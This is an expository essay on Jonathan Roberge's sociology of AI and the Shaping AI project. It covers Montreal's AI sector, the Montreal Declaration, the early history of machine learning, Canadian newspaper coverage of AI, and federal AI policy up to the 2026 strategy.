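# Jonathan Roberge and the Shaping AI project on public controversies over artificial intelligence

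## Roberge's early work on AI and The Cultural Life of Machine Learning (to 2021)

Jonathan Roberge is a sociologist in Montreal who studies artificial intelligence (AI) as a cultural and political matter. He works at the Institut national de la recherche scientifique (INRS), a graduate research university within Quebec's public Université du Québec network. He also led the Canadian team of Shaping AI, a project that began in 2021 and studied public disputes over AI in Canada, France, Germany and the United Kingdom.

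Roberge is also a researcher at CIRST, Montreal's interuniversity centre for the social study of science and technology. The centre lists the project in its research programme as *Shaping 21st Century AI* and lists work by his group among its publications, such as *If (world2vec) Then vec2politics* by Chartier-Edwards, Grenier and Roberge (2024).

Roberge came to AI through his work on digital culture. According to the editors' biographical note in *The Cultural Life of Machine Learning* (2021), he has held a Canada Research Chair in Digital Culture since 2012, and his research group, the Nenic Lab, grew out of it. He had earlier edited *Algorithmic Cultures* (2016). In work with the sociologist Robert Seyfert, he argued that any algorithmic system involves many people and machines and that its opacity comes largely from their interactions, so an algorithm shouldn't be pictured as a single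 sealed black box.

### Four terms

Roberge's studies draw on science and technology studies (STS), the social study of how people make, use and dispute scientific knowledge and technologies. Four terms from that field recur in his work. Google's Perspective, which scores online comments by how likely readers are to find them "toxic", can illustrate all four. As Mendon-Plasek (2020) recounts in *Mechanized Significance and Machine Learning*, crowd workers rated more than 100,000 comments from Wikipedia's discussion pages, and developers trained a classifier to reproduce the ratings. Soon after its public release in 2017, it became clear that the classifier gave higher toxicity scores to comments containing words such as "woman", "black" or "gay".

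A **controversy** is a public dispute in which the facts, purpose or acceptability of a technology is still unsettled. People could argue over whether Perspective's scores were accurate and whether a company should score speech at all. **Interpretative flexibility** means that different groups can understand the same technology in different ways before one meaning settles. In *Sciences et dissonances*, Chartier-Edwards, Grenier and colleagues take the term from the sociologists Trevor Pinch and Wiebe Bijker. A newspaper might see Perspective as a way to keep its comment pages open, while a gay commenter might see it as a machine that treats the word for their identity as an insult.

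**Translation** means recasting other people's interests and problems so that they support one's own project. Google and its sister unit Jigsaw recast publishers' trouble with abusive comments as a classification task, and displayed the *New York Times* and the *Guardian* among their partners. **Closure** is the process by which a controversy ends or drops from view, whether or not anyone has solved the underlying problem. Perspective's developers retrained the classifier with added harmless comments containing the identity words, and this produced the technical result they wanted. If the dispute stops there, it has reached closure, even though nobody has settled whose idea of toxicity the classifier should follow.

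### Montreal's AI sector

Roberge's first large study of AI was about his own city, Montreal. For *Deep Learning's Governmentality*, a chapter published in 2019, Roberge, Morin and Senneville followed the city's AI sector from 2016 to 2018. They interviewed 12 machine learning specialists and 4 science journalists, and collected more than 400 articles from local newspapers and monthlies in French and English.

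Deep learning, the technique behind the AI boom, trains neural networks with many layers of adjustable numbers on large amounts of data. Roberge and colleagues thought the inside of such a network was hard to understand, but that the money and decisions around it were even harder to understand. Their guiding concept was governmentality, Michel Foucault's term for power that gets people to govern themselves, more by arranging knowledge, incentives and techniques than by command.

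They mainly argue that university, company and government interests in Montreal had become intertwined, and much of the evidence is on the public record. Quebec's government set up an AI cluster with an initial budget of C$100 million. About 80% of the cluster's funds went to MILA, the institute directed by the deep learning pioneer Yoshua Bengio. A businessman who helped to lead the cluster became head of MILA's board several months later. Bengio also co-founded Element AI, a company that raised large sums of venture capital without a proper product on the market and drew on a network of more than 20 academic fellows. In January 2019 MILA moved into a converted textile factory where Element AI already had offices, and Element AI greeted it on Facebook with "see you in the stairwell". The building also housed the AI laboratories of a bank and a military contractor.

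Ministers wanted a visible success, and the press made Bengio its hero, naming him in 126 of the 161 articles on AI that the newspaper *La Presse* published between May 2016 and July 2017. Companies needed recruits and early access to new research, while researchers needed computing power and data that only companies had. Dual affiliation, under which a professor keeps a university post and works part-time for a firm such as Google or DeepMind, helped both. So did open science, since industrial laboratories that let staff publish could hire people who would otherwise have stayed in universities.

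Roberge and colleagues objected that the people involved presented a chain of choices as a necessity, with few checks on any of them. They did not describe a conspiracy, and they rejected the idea that public talk about AI simply hid an underlying truth. A computer scientist in healthcare compared the funding to betting millions on a single number at roulette. Another scientist called open science "just fake" because he could do nothing with an algorithm that companies shared without the data.

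These vivid remarks come from a minority of interviewees. Most held largely consensual views, and only two or three were critical. The appointments and budgets show that the interests overlapped. The claim that this overlap was starving other kinds of research rests on the accounts of a handful of people, at least two of whom reported that they had hardly any graduate students left.

In a master's thesis that Roberge supervised, Senneville Robert compared Montreal with Toronto through 12 interviews and a review of the daily press. Representatives of Montreal's AI sector identified more strongly with "ethical and responsible" AI than their Toronto counterparts, which Senneville Robert attributed to structural conditions. Translation was one of the thesis's key terms, and Roberge, Senneville and Morin used the verb in the title of their next article, *How to translate artificial intelligence?*,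 which INRS lists under 2020 with the subtitle *Myths and justifications in public discourse*.

### The Montreal Declaration

Montreal's ethical reputation owed much to the Montreal Declaration for a Responsible Development of Artificial Intelligence, a set of ten principles that the Université de Montréal put to public consultation from November 2017. Roberge and colleagues found the principles abstract and some of them naive, such as the demand that AI development help eliminate domination based on differences of power, wealth or knowledge. They considered "co-construction" with the public a malleable, if not shallow, phrase. They saw the whole AI ethics movement as self-regulation, "a loose, sickly effort to not legislate".

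That criticism concerns what the Declaration demanded of anyone. The 2019 chapter offers no evidence about who took part in the consultation or what they said, so it does not support the further claim that critical voices were kept out. The organisers of the Montréal Declaration count some 15 workshops and more than 500 citizens, experts and stakeholders.

Dilhac and Abrassart (2018), who directed the consultation, report in *Démarche et méthodologie* that they were asked whether writing principles for AI amounted to endorsing it. Workshop participants read a short story set in 2025, identified the ethical problems it raised and proposed measures for 2018 to 2020. At a table on employment, researchers and other experts asked how anyone could stay independent of the largest technology companies, and whether productivity gains would pay for the social transition if firms avoided tax. All the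 tables agreed on three priorities: training for everyone, independent bodies to manage AI, and legal provisions. Participants thus asked for legislation, which Roberge and colleagues thought the ethics movement was trying to avoid.

Still, the total of 500 participants is weak evidence that participation was broad. Dilhac and Abrassart's chart of participants by sex covers 122 men and 105 women, fewer than half of the total. They also report that a large majority had post-secondary education and were between 19 and 34.

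The format also limited the discussion. It started from seven principles that the organisers had already drafted, and the task was to prepare a responsible deployment of AI in Quebec. Participants could say they wanted less AI, but the exercise had no step for that answer. Committees of experts then developed the recommendations, and Dilhac and Abrassart acknowledge that the Declaration does not simply record what people said in the workshops.

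The discussion at one table illustrates how a demand can soften along the way. Eight citizens in a Montreal library discussed self-driving cars and proposed, among other things, a committee of several parties with real power to decide on incidents and injustices. For their closing exercise, they wrote a newspaper front page dated March 2020 that announced a training course in public libraries, with the committee as one item on the syllabus. So critics did take part, and comparing the tables' proposals with the final text could show how much of their criticism survived the drafting.

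### An "end-to-end" sociology

Roberge and colleagues ended the 2019 chapter by naming critical AI studies, a field still taking shape, in which humanities and social science researchers study the assumptions, institutions and power behind AI. In 2018, Roberge, Michael Castelle of the University of Warwick and Thomas Crosbie of the Royal Danish Defence College had organised a workshop on the theme at INRS, titled *The Cultural Life of Machine Learning*. Roberge and Castelle then edited a book of the same title, published in 2021. Its nine chapters include their own, "Toward an End-to-End Sociology of 21st-Century Machine Learning".

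The phrase "end-to-end" comes from engineering. Older speech recognisers had separate parts for picking out sounds, matching them to words and guessing the sentence, and engineers tuned each part on its own. In end-to-end learning, they train one model to turn recordings into text, so a mistake in the text leads to adjustments throughout the model. Roberge and Castelle want sociology to cover a similar range, from the choices that produced a technique to the consequences of its use.

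Roberge and Castelle criticize a familiar way of explaining harm, in which investigators trace a system's discrimination to a cause such as a skewed dataset, and engineers repair it. They call this "largely (if unconsciously) a positivist project". It treats the technology as a finished object with effects, and so leaves the remedy to technicians. It overlooks the "sociotechnical genesis" of AI, meaning who decided that this was a problem for a machine and what they agreed to count as a right answer.

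The argument for looking beyond the dataset is persuasive, but it is less persuasive as a reason not to start there. Someone wrongly denied a loan by a model has good reason to want the data checked first.

### Why teach machines to judge?

Mendon-Plasek's chapter, the second in the book, makes the strongest case for looking at origins. Mendon-Plasek traces machine learning's way of framing problems to the pattern recognition research of the 1950s and 1960s, above all to attempts to make machines read letters, although textbooks usually present machine learning as a branch of AI.

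In 1955 Oliver Selfridge and Gerald Dinneen of Lincoln Laboratory worked on getting a machine to tell a printed A from a printed O. They chose letters because straight lines seemed too simple and faces too complicated. The machine put each image through sequences of operations, and they kept the operations whose results separated the As from the Os, without writing down a definition of an A. Dinneen defined a pattern as the class of all images that cause the same output in the machine, so the As did not need to have any one thing in common. Selfridge defended the method's dependence on examples as a virtue because he thought people also learn what is significant from experience alone.

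Machines that learned from examples were attractive because they let people act without understanding. They did not need a list of every smudge and typeface, which nobody could have written in advance. Selfridge and Dinneen did some of their research in their lunch hours. There was little demand from customers, however. As late as 1968, the engineer J. Rabinow wrote that no one had ever asked his firm, "not even semi-seriously", for a self-programming reading machine.

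Mendon-Plasek attributes the eventual success of learning to two problems in the field. Researchers could not compare their machines or explain why pattern recognition was a discipline that deserved its own jobs and funding. John Munson's project at the Stanford Research Institute illustrates the problem of comparison. His team trained a system on programming characters handwritten by 12 people and tested it on characters from four others, and it got 80% right. Munson knew that the figure meant little by itself, because it depended on how the team had collected, scanned and cleaned the characters.

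In 1957 C. K. Chow, at the Burroughs Corporation, proposed a common measure from statistical decision theory. Abraham Wald had developed that theory by treating statistical decisions as a game between an experimenter and nature. Chow's point was that mistakes differ in their consequences: it may be worse to register a four as a nine than as an asterisk. A loss function puts a number on each outcome. For an image *x*, the expected loss of a decision *a* is

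R(a | x) = Σ L(a, c) · P(c | x),

where the sum runs over the possible characters *c*, L(a, c) is the cost of deciding *a* when the truth is *c*, and P(c | x) is the probability of *c* given the image. The machine should take the decision with the lowest R.

Suppose a smudged digit is a 4 with probability 0.6 and a 9 with probability 0.4. If only the error rate matters, the machine should register a 4. Now suppose a wrong digit carries a loss of 10 and a refusal to read carries a loss of 3. Registering a 4 has an expected loss of 0.4 × 10 = 4, registering a 9 has 6, and refusing has 3, so the machine should pass the envelope to a clerk. The image is the same in both cases, but the answer changes because someone has judged how bad each outcome is.

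By 1962 N. Abramson and D. Braverman had set out what researchers soon called supervised learning, in which a machine learns from labelled examples. By 1964 researchers also had a name for learning without labels, unsupervised learning. Many machine builders ignored the theory until the early 1970s. They saw little use for theorems if a reading machine got 99% of the letters right. But the two categories gave the field a shared vocabulary, and researchers still use them to organise machine learning.

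Donald MacKay, one of the field's early theorists, held that a pattern is always a pattern for some agent with some purpose, and that pattern recognition is ill-defined until both are specified. Researchers of the period considered a narrow use a strength. This focus was lost in Perspective, whose developers trained a classifier on crowd workers' ratings and then used it in place of the workers to label all 63 million Wikipedia discussion comments from 2004 to 2015.

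Mendon-Plasek works from technical papers and conference proceedings, which are good evidence of the reasons researchers gave one another. They are weaker evidence for his larger claim that methods for recognizing letters came to be used for judging people. Some theorists did see little difference between patterns in nature and patterns in society. But the chapter ends in the 1970s and connects to present systems mostly through similarities between old and new arguments. *Irreducible worlds of inexhaustible meaning*, a later article, cites the chapter and goes back to the learning programs of the early 1950s, which their makers also valued for situations where causes were ill-defined or unknown.

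### What kind of learning?

The question in the title of the third chapter, "What Kind of Learning Is Machine Learning?", arises because early researchers used "learning" in several senses at once. In 1955 Willis Ware, who chaired the conference session where Selfridge and Dinneen presented, warned against "'Giant Brain' ballyhoo". In 1971 the Russian scientist Alexander Lerner wrote that learning was no longer a mystery of living beings and meant minimising a loss function.

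Roberge and colleagues took much the same view of deep learning in their Montreal study, describing its "learning" as adaptation and self-tweaking. Guile (2023), by contrast, accepts that a machine learns when it perceives patterns in data, but considers this narrower than the learning described by sociocultural theory, in which people learn through shared tools and through one another.

The disagreement is partly about what "learning" means. Machines clearly learn if the word means getting better at a task through examples. But if it means joining a practice in which one can also question the task, Perspective's classifier does not learn, because it can adjust a score but has no way to question the definition of "toxic". Today's chatbots will argue with a user about that definition at length, so it is harder than it was in 2021 to say which machines learn in this second sense.

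The wording matters, though, because saying that a machine has learned to judge suggests that the judgement is now its own. But somebody chose the costs, as Chow's weights show, and in Perspective's case crowd workers also supplied the judgements.

### The remaining chapters and the test of the programme

"The Other Cambridge Analytics" is also about the history of machine learning, specifically early "artificial intelligence" in American political science. Its title plays on Cambridge Analytica, the consultancy notorious for using Facebook data in political campaigns. "Adversariality in Machine Learning Systems" is about neural networks and the limits of knowledge. In current engineering, an adversarial input is one altered, often imperceptibly, to make a model fail.

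Roberge and Castelle also set the volume the question of how to theorise a machine's capacity to produce something new. "Machinic Encounters" proposes a sociology of relations with machines. "AlphaGo's Deep Play" treats the success of DeepMind's Go program as a social drama, a public event whose meaning depended on its audience as well as the moves.

"Planetary Intelligence" covers the logistics of extractive industry, and governmentality is again a theme. The last chapter, on governance mechanisms for AI, returns to the problem of the Montreal Declaration: whether reforms in the name of fairness can succeed, or whether the industry will absorb them.

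The case of Perspective suggests that an end-to-end sociology can guide an actual study, at least on a small scale. Mendon-Plasek follows that one system from the definition of toxicity through labelling and training to its public failure and repair. The case also partly supports the editors' opponents, because adding data did correct the scores. The downstream explanation was good enough for that fault, but it did not help with the choice to define toxicity by whether a comment would make someone leave a discussion.

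The Montreal study covered money, careers and public discussion, but it did not follow any single algorithm into use. The history of letter recognition covers the technique closely but includes little about the people whose documents the machines read. Neither study traces a larger system from development through to the people it affects, partly because access is limited, as the scientist who could get the algorithm but not the data had found.

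The programme also lacks a rule for where to begin and when to stop. Every dataset has a history, and so does every institution that paid for one. A researcher who wants findings that others can check has to narrow the material, for instance to moments when people argue publicly about a system and have to give their reasons.

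## The start of Shaping AI and its study of Canadian newspapers (2021 to 2023)

Shaping AI narrowed its material to public disputes. Its full title is *Shaping 21st Century AI: Controversies and Closure in Media, Policy, and Research*. Its hypothesis is that AI gets its public meaning through disputes, and that these tend to close. In INRS's announcement of the grant, Laberge (2020) quoted Roberge's view that 21st-century AI was "still forming and adapting to society".

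The money came from the Open Research Area, an agreement under which the research councils of France, Germany, the United Kingdom and Canada jointly fund social science. Eight researchers shared more than C$2.4 million. Nearly C$370,000 of it, about 15%, came from Canada's Social Sciences and Humanities Research Council. Chartier-Edwards and colleagues write that the consortium's work ran from 2021 to 2024.

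| Country | Institutions | Leaders | What made the country interesting to the project |
|---|---|---|---|
| Canada | INRS; Algorithmic Media Observatory, Concordia University | Jonathan Roberge, with Fenwick McKelvey | Bengio and his fellow deep learning pioneer Geoffrey Hinton, and generous public funding |
| France | médialab, Sciences Po | Donato Ricci | A state policy of "AI for humanity" |
| Germany | Humboldt Institute for Internet and Society; University of Bremen | Christian Katzenbach | An AI industry alongside strict data protection |
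| United Kingdom | University of Warwick | Noortje Marres, with Michael Castelle | A strong financial technology sector and DeepMind |

Each team planned to study media, public policy, scientific research and public engagement, which would allow comparisons between these areas within a country and between countries. The study period began in 2012, the year Hinton's team won the ImageNet image recognition contest with deep learning. The choice of countries followed the funding call. All four governments wanted to lead in AI, so the comparison includes no country without that ambition.

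### Five publications and 14 journalists

The Canadian team began by studying the press. In *Entraîner l'actualité* (*Training the News* in English, 2023), Dandurand, Blottière and colleagues asked how newspapers had shaped disputes over AI and helped to close them. A journal article from the study, *Freezing out*, appeared the same year. Later reports covered AI governance (Shaping AI's *Northern Lights and Silicon Dreams*) and AI researchers.

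Dandurand and colleagues wanted articles from 13 outlets, but the cost of the data limited them to five. They collected 7,244 articles from 2012 to 2021: 2,788 from the *Globe and Mail*, 2,295 from *La Presse*, 1,152 from *Le Devoir*, 954 from the *Toronto Star* and 55 from the magazine *Maclean's*. The *Globe and Mail* and *La Presse* supplied 70% of the articles. The sample does not include television, radio or tabloids.

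The search terms included "algorithm", "machine learning" and the abbreviations AI and IA. These also returned video game reviews, where "AI" means computer-controlled characters, and stories about the insurer iA Financial Group. Dandurand and colleagues kept these articles in the collection.

They also listed about 60 journalists who had covered AI and interviewed 14 of them between June and September 2021. Half worked in French and half in English. Only one was a woman and all but one were white, which Dandurand and colleagues considered typical of AI reporters in Canada. Each interview lasted one to two hours and followed the same 19 questions.

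### Who appears in the coverage

The team used named-entity recognition to find out who appeared in the articles. The software splits a text into words. A model trained on hand-labelled texts then uses each word and its neighbours to predict whether the word belongs to the name of a person, an organisation or a place. In "Mr. Bengio joined Google", it should label "Bengio" as a person and "Google" as an organisation. The researchers then merge variants such as "Bengio" and "Yoshua Bengio" and count them.

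| Name | Role | Mentions | Articles |
|---|---|---|---|
| Yoshua Bengio | Head of Mila, co-founder of Element AI | 491 | 344 |
| Geoffrey Hinton | University of Toronto, Google | 190 | 117 |
| Stephen Hawking | Physicist | 71 | 63 |
| Jean-François Gagné | Co-founder of Element AI | 65 | 32 |
| Joëlle Pineau | McGill University, Facebook | 48 | 30 |
| Yann LeCun | Chief AI scientist at Meta | 24 | 15 |
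| Yves Gingras | Historian and sociologist of science, critic of AI hype | 8 | 7 |

The Terminator was mentioned 79 times, while Dandurand and colleagues emphasise that no critical AI researcher appeared more than 40 times. That threshold is less telling than it sounds, because LeCun, who shared the 2018 Turing Award with Bengio and Hinton, also falls below it. The gap between Bengio and Gingras is better evidence, since Bengio was mentioned about 60 times as often.

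Even so, Bengio appears in fewer than 5% of the articles. Dandurand and colleagues cite Roberge's earlier Montreal study as finding him in 93% of *La Presse*'s articles on AI, although the count in that study, 126 of 161, comes to 78%. Either share is far higher, but it describes one newspaper in the months when the city's AI sector was taking off, so his prominence depends heavily on how broad a sample is used.

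Counting names shows who is visible. It can't show whether a journalist quoted someone or only mentioned them, or whether the article was flattering.

### What the articles were about

Topic modelling sorts a large collection of texts by subject without a predefined list of subjects. Dandurand and colleagues first tried three common methods, which required them to set the number of topics beforehand. The results were lopsided and often meaningless, so the team switched to Top2Vec.

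Top2Vec gives every article and every word a position in a space with many dimensions. Articles with similar content end up close together, and words end up near the articles they are typical of. The program then looks for dense clusters of articles and treats each as a topic, so the number of topics comes from the data. Finally, it lists the words nearest to the centre of each cluster. The researchers read those words and the articles nearest to the centre, then name the topic.

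The method uncovered an experiment that the owner of the *Toronto Star* had not publicised. One cluster's typical words included "metroland", "wordsmith", "reviewed" and "automatically". Its articles were the newspaper's reports on junior hockey games in Quebec, which a program named Wordsmith had written from match statistics and which nobody had checked before publication. The model had grouped these articles by the wording of a disclaimer at the foot of each one.

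The program found 39 topics in French and 55 in English, which the researchers grouped into six broad themes. Business, the economy and the funding of AI accounted for 2,526 articles and 27 topics, while applications such as health care, gadgets and transport accounted for 2,010 articles and 31 topics. Dandurand and colleagues call each of these two the main theme at different points. Ethics and social debates had ten topics.

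They also counted how many articles ran in each newspaper section. Their summary says nearly 45% of the French-language articles ran in the business pages, but their detailed count gives 1,108 of 3,318, or 33.4%. In *Le Devoir*, 22.5% of articles ran in the business pages and 13.7% in technology and science. The remaining articles imply a business share of about 39% for *La Presse*, so neither newspaper reaches 45%, and a third is the safer figure. Even that may be too high, since a story about the insurer iA would count as AI news in the business pages. The English data had no section labels, so they don't show whether the *Globe and Mail* followed the same pattern.

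### Three phases

Dandurand and colleagues divide the decade into three phases. From 2012 to 2016, journalists introduced AI to readers, usually as an exciting novelty. Coverage peaked between 2017 and 2020, and disputes became a regular part of it. Coverage then levelled off, journalists took AI for granted, and "ethics", as in the Montreal Declaration, became the normal language for criticising AI.

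The article counts support the rise and the plateau. The interpretation draws partly on the idea of a hype cycle, in which inflated expectations lead to disappointment and then to more modest hopes. Some of the journalists used the same idea to describe their own work. They mostly dated the start of the excitement to 2014 or 2015, but the number of articles did not rise sharply until just before 2017.

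### How journalists chose their stories

The interviews help explain the pattern. Editors rarely dictated an angle, and the journalists considered themselves independent. But they shared an interest in technology and a sense of what readers wanted, so their stories were similar. One journalist estimated that 90% of technology coverage had a "wow" tone.

Money also affected the coverage. Canadian newspapers' revenue had fallen from C$4.9 billion to C$1.9 billion since 2008, and the number of full-time journalists from 13,500 to 10,500. *La Presse* had tried a separate technology section, but advertisers showed little interest and it closed within months. A freelancer said that a 1,000-word column took two days and paid C$200. With a deadline the next day, he called people he knew would answer the phone.

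An editor assigned a journalist and two other reporters to find industrial uses of AI in Quebec, after companies had spent two years announcing partnerships and customers. They found almost nothing. One small company said its deep learning system was about to take over a production line, but when the journalist visited, the system wasn't ready. He wrote the article and shelved it, hoping the system would eventually work. It still wasn't running in 2021. The article appeared after the researchers interviewed him, and its last section described the failures.

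The reporter knew of a failure and didn't think it was a story, which is direct evidence of how optimism gets into the news. But it is one case, and he said his newsroom had since decided to demand concrete examples and stop glorifying AI.

### Element AI

Element AI, founded in 2016, is the clearest example of closure. Newspapers presented the company as a future rival to Google and Facebook, and in 2019 the *Globe and Mail* ran a quote about the dream that the next Google would be Canadian. That year the Caisse de dépôt et placement du Québec, which manages the province's public pension money, joined the company's investors. One interviewee said several journalists knew at the time that Element AI had no working product.

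On November 30, 2020, the American software company ServiceNow announced that it was buying Element AI. Within hours Element AI was laying off staff. Three weeks later the *Globe and Mail* revealed, citing a document, that the price was $230 million and that the founders had lost most of the value of their stakes.

Coverage then turned modestly critical. A columnist in the *Journal de Québec* wrote that the company had not exactly been a jewel of the economy, and an editorial in *La Presse* concluded that at least they had tried. In 2022 *La Presse* reported that only 6% of Quebec companies used AI. Its columnist Jean-Philippe Décarie saw this as a reason to promote AI harder and did not consider that AI might be difficult to put to use.

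The sale made it clear that Element AI would not be the next Google, but the dispute over public spending dropped from view. In 2018 the federal government had committed C$950 million to five innovation "superclusters", one of them run by Scale AI in Montreal. In late 2020 the Parliamentary Budget Officer could not say whether the programme would speed up innovation. Scale AI managed more than C$280 million of government money in 2020–21, yet it came up only occasionally in the 14 interviews. A journalist explained that reporters covered the companies that received money but rarely the people who handed it out.

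Dandurand and colleagues make a good case that this subject was neglected. Their account of how the Element AI dispute faded relies on selected articles, and a monthly count of stories about the company would be stronger evidence.

### Sidewalk Labs and Clearview AI

Sidewalk Labs, a sister company of Google, won a bid in 2017 to develop a 12-acre site on Toronto's waterfront as a "smart city" full of sensors. Critics asked who would own the data. The company hired the privacy expert Ann Cavoukian and proposed an independent trust to manage "urban data", but opposition grew and Cavoukian resigned. Residents organised under the slogan #BlockSidewalk, and the Canadian Civil Liberties Association sued all three levels of government. In 2020, early in the pandemic, Sidewalk Labs abandoned the project.

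Clearview AI, an American company, built a facial recognition tool using pictures it had taken from social media without consent. Its Canadian clients included the national police and nearly 20 other police services. It left Canada in July 2020 during an investigation by the federal privacy commissioner.

Both disputes ended when a company withdrew. The opponents got much of what they wanted, but Canada still had no specific law on facial recognition or on data collected in public spaces. Dandurand and colleagues see the Clearview affair as a brief interruption in the praise of a "fourth industrial revolution". The affair also shows that newspapers could keep up critical reporting when there was a named company, an identifiable harm and an official investigation to follow.

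### Was the coverage uncritical?

Neither computer method measured whether an article was critical. Inferring from topics and names that coverage was uncritical requires assuming that business reporters repeat companies' claims and that computer scientists promote AI. Both assumptions are doubtful. The *Globe and Mail* ran its revelations about Element AI and a long investigation of Sidewalk Labs in its business section. Bengio campaigned against autonomous weapons, and the only critic Dandurand and colleagues found appearing regularly, Hawking, was a physicist with no special expertise in AI.

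They answer that Bengio, in his criticism, still presents AI as inevitable and asks only that people develop it responsibly. This is a fair point, but it changes the meaning of "uncritical". An article can be uncritical because the journalist repeats a claim without checking it, or because the journalist never asks whether anyone should build the system at all. The evidence for the second kind is stronger. The journalists themselves agreed that AI was beneficial, especially in health care, and here to stay, and that its problems concerned ethics and privacy.

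The evidence for the first kind is mostly the journalists' own impressions. Some thought positive and negative stories were fairly well balanced. Blottiere's (2022) master's thesis, *Entre économie politique des controverses et visibilités controversées*, which Roberge supervised, used the same 14 interviews and placed more weight on change over time. In his account, coverage soon shifted toward failures because of the lack of concrete results. Dandurand and colleagues, by contrast, conclude that failures rarely made the news.

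A simple direct test would be to have two people independently read a random sample of the articles and record whether each one questions a claim or quotes a critic.

### Five recommendations

Dandurand and colleagues end with advice to newsrooms:

1. Invest in technology journalism, so that business desks are not left to cover social questions they are poorly equipped to investigate.
2. Stop treating AI as prophecy, and separate what it does now from what its promoters expect.
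3. Follow the money, especially public money that passes through semi-public organisations.
4. Use more varied sources, including social scientists.
5. Encourage journalists, newsrooms and data teams to work together.

Most of this costs money, which newsrooms lacked, according to the team's own interviews. The second item costs little and would have improved the coverage of Element AI. The team also planned a database of Canadian social scientists who study AI, which would directly address the freelancer's problem if the people listed respond to journalists.

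### After ChatGPT

The articles end in 2021 and the interviews took place that summer, so the study describes the press before OpenAI released ChatGPT in November 2022. *News coverage of artificial intelligence reflects business and government hype* (Dandurand, McKelvey and Roberge, 2023) presented the findings to a general audience in April 2023, when chatbots were constantly in the news. Readers could easily miss that the study predates ChatGPT, given that timing and the present-tense headline.

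Later evidence broadly points the same way. The Reuters Institute's *How news coverage, often uncritical, helps build up the AI hype*, written after Twitter became X in 2023, concludes from research that industry sources tend to lead news coverage of AI, and that journalists often take claims about what AI can do now and will be able to do at face value. It also credits some very good reporters and criticizes sensational stories about killer robots and existential risk. Because it assesses the research as a whole, it can't isolate what changed after ChatGPT, in Canada or elsewhere.

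The plateau of 2021 didn't last, and the sources' message has also changed. In 2023 Hinton and Bengio began to warn publicly that advanced AI could be catastrophic. Researchers who repeated the Canadian name count might find the same computer scientists at the top, but they could no longer treat that prominence as a sign of promotion and would have to record what the scientists said.

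## Canadian policy, AI researchers and French-language AI (2023 to 2026)

After studying the press, Roberge's team studied the officials who fund and regulate AI and the scientists who build it. *Northern Lights and Silicon Dreams*, the second Canadian report, came out in April 2024 and covers AI governance from 2011 to 2022. Fenwick McKelvey and Sophie Toupin coordinated the research. According to McKelvey's *New Report* (2024), the main finding is that Canada governs AI mainly through economic and industrial policy, and that its symbolic investment in AI dampens discussion of the risks.

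Industrial policy is a government's effort to build up a chosen sector. Officials pursuing it for AI ask how more companies could make and use the technology, whereas a regulator would ask which uses to allow and who is responsible for mistakes.

### Four cases

Canada's federal Directive on Automated Decision-Making, in place since 2019, requires officials who want software to make or support a decision about someone to complete an algorithmic impact assessment. This is a questionnaire about the system and the people it affects, and its score determines the safeguards, such as how closely a human must be involved. McKelvey and Joanna Redden, writing in The Conversation on the day the report appeared, counted only 18 published assessments.

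They also presented a register of 303 AI applications in Canadian government agencies. That figure can't be compared directly with the eighteen published assessments, because the register covers agencies across Canada while the directive binds only federal ones. Still, eighteen in five years is so few that outsiders can't tell whether departments rarely used such systems or skipped the assessment.

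Departments can also demand information before signing a procurement contract. McKelvey and Redden report that federal procurement policies largely sidelined AI's social impacts and treated AI as a way to deliver services. The Centre for Media, Technology and Democracy's *Weak Privacy, Weak Procurement* describes how companies such as Clearview AI could exploit lax transparency requirements when they dealt with public bodies. It recommends mandatory impact assessments, with consequences for departments that don't comply. This recommendation is sensible because few assessments have been published.

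McKelvey and Redden call the government's consultations on facial recognition "largely theatrical", meaning that officials collected opinions while adoption went ahead despite deep public concern. They argue that, more broadly, Canadian AI governance has no clear requirement to consult and no effective way to use the responses in decisions.

The fourth case, the Canadian Institute for Advanced Research (CIFAR), is a charity funded by the governments of Canada, Alberta and Quebec, and by companies and foundations. In the 1980s it supported Geoffrey Hinton's post at the University of Toronto as part of its first AI programme, which closed in 1995. Hinton returned in 2004 with a proposal for a programme on neural networks. A CIFAR director told members of Parliament that the idea was unpopular and hard to fund, in testimony reproduced by openparliament.ca.

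CIFAR now awards research chairs under the Pan-Canadian AI Strategy of 2017, which also supports three institutes: Mila in Montreal, the Vector Institute in Toronto and Amii in Edmonton. Chartier-Edwards and colleagues object that CIFAR does not disclose who sits on the scientific committee for these government-funded chairs or exactly how it distributes them. The early support for neural networks was very successful, but that does not justify secrecy about public money.

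The budget supports the claim about industrial policy. In April 2024 the prime minister announced C$2.4 billion to increase the use of AI, and McKelvey and Redden calculate that 4% of it, just under C$100 million, was for social impacts. A royal commission had already recommended public support for AI research in the early 1980s, as a means to economic development and national unity.

It is harder to show that national pride dampens criticism. Four case studies can document what officials left out, which McKelvey lists as Indigenous rights and data sovereignty, the cultural sector and the environment, but they can't establish that pride was the reason for these omissions.

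### The Artificial Intelligence and Data Act

The Artificial Intelligence and Data Act (AIDA) was the federal government's first attempt at a general AI law. It was the last part of Bill C-27, introduced in 2022, and would have placed duties on companies responsible for "high-impact" systems.

McKelvey and Redden's main objections were that the government had drafted AIDA without meaningful public consultation and that the act did not apply to the government's own use of AI. Public-sector unions and the Canadian Labour Congress wanted it to cover departments, agencies and Crown corporations. The European Union's AI Act does apply to public institutions.

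The 2019 directive already covered federal departments, as a defender of the bill could point out. But it is an internal rule that the government can change without a vote in Parliament, and its record on published assessments was poor. A law would have been more useful to someone refused a visa after an automated screening.

McKelvey and Redden wanted Parliament to separate AIDA from the rest of the bill and send it back for consultation. Instead, the whole bill lapsed when the parliamentary session ended in January 2025. The AI Policy Observatory for the World of Work describes the result as a significant regulatory gap. Later that year, TCIS (2025) told the government that industry was reluctant to make major AI investments without clear rules.

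### The current federal strategy

The government held another consultation before writing its next AI strategy. *Engagements on Canada’s Next AI Strategy* (2026), from ISED, the department responsible for innovation, science and economic development, calls it the largest in the department's history. Respondents' requests included transparent governance and risk-based regulation. The campaign group OpenMedia criticized the consultation in *Canada’s Consultation for AI Strategy Sidelines Public Interest*. In *Final Report to the AI Strategy Task Force*, Taylor Owen, a member of the government's task force, favours targeted use of existing mechanisms over a separate AI law and cites a figure of 88% of Canadians in favour of stronger AI governance.

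The outcome was *Canada's National Artificial Intelligence Strategy: AI for All* (Government of Canada, 2026). The first of its six pillars is protection, under which the government promises modern privacy and online safety laws and stronger national capabilities in AI safety. The other pillars are skills, shared prosperity, Canadian computing infrastructure, support for Canadian companies and international alliances. The government wants the share of businesses using AI to rise from 12% to 60% by 2034, and hopes for up to 250,000 new jobs by 2031.

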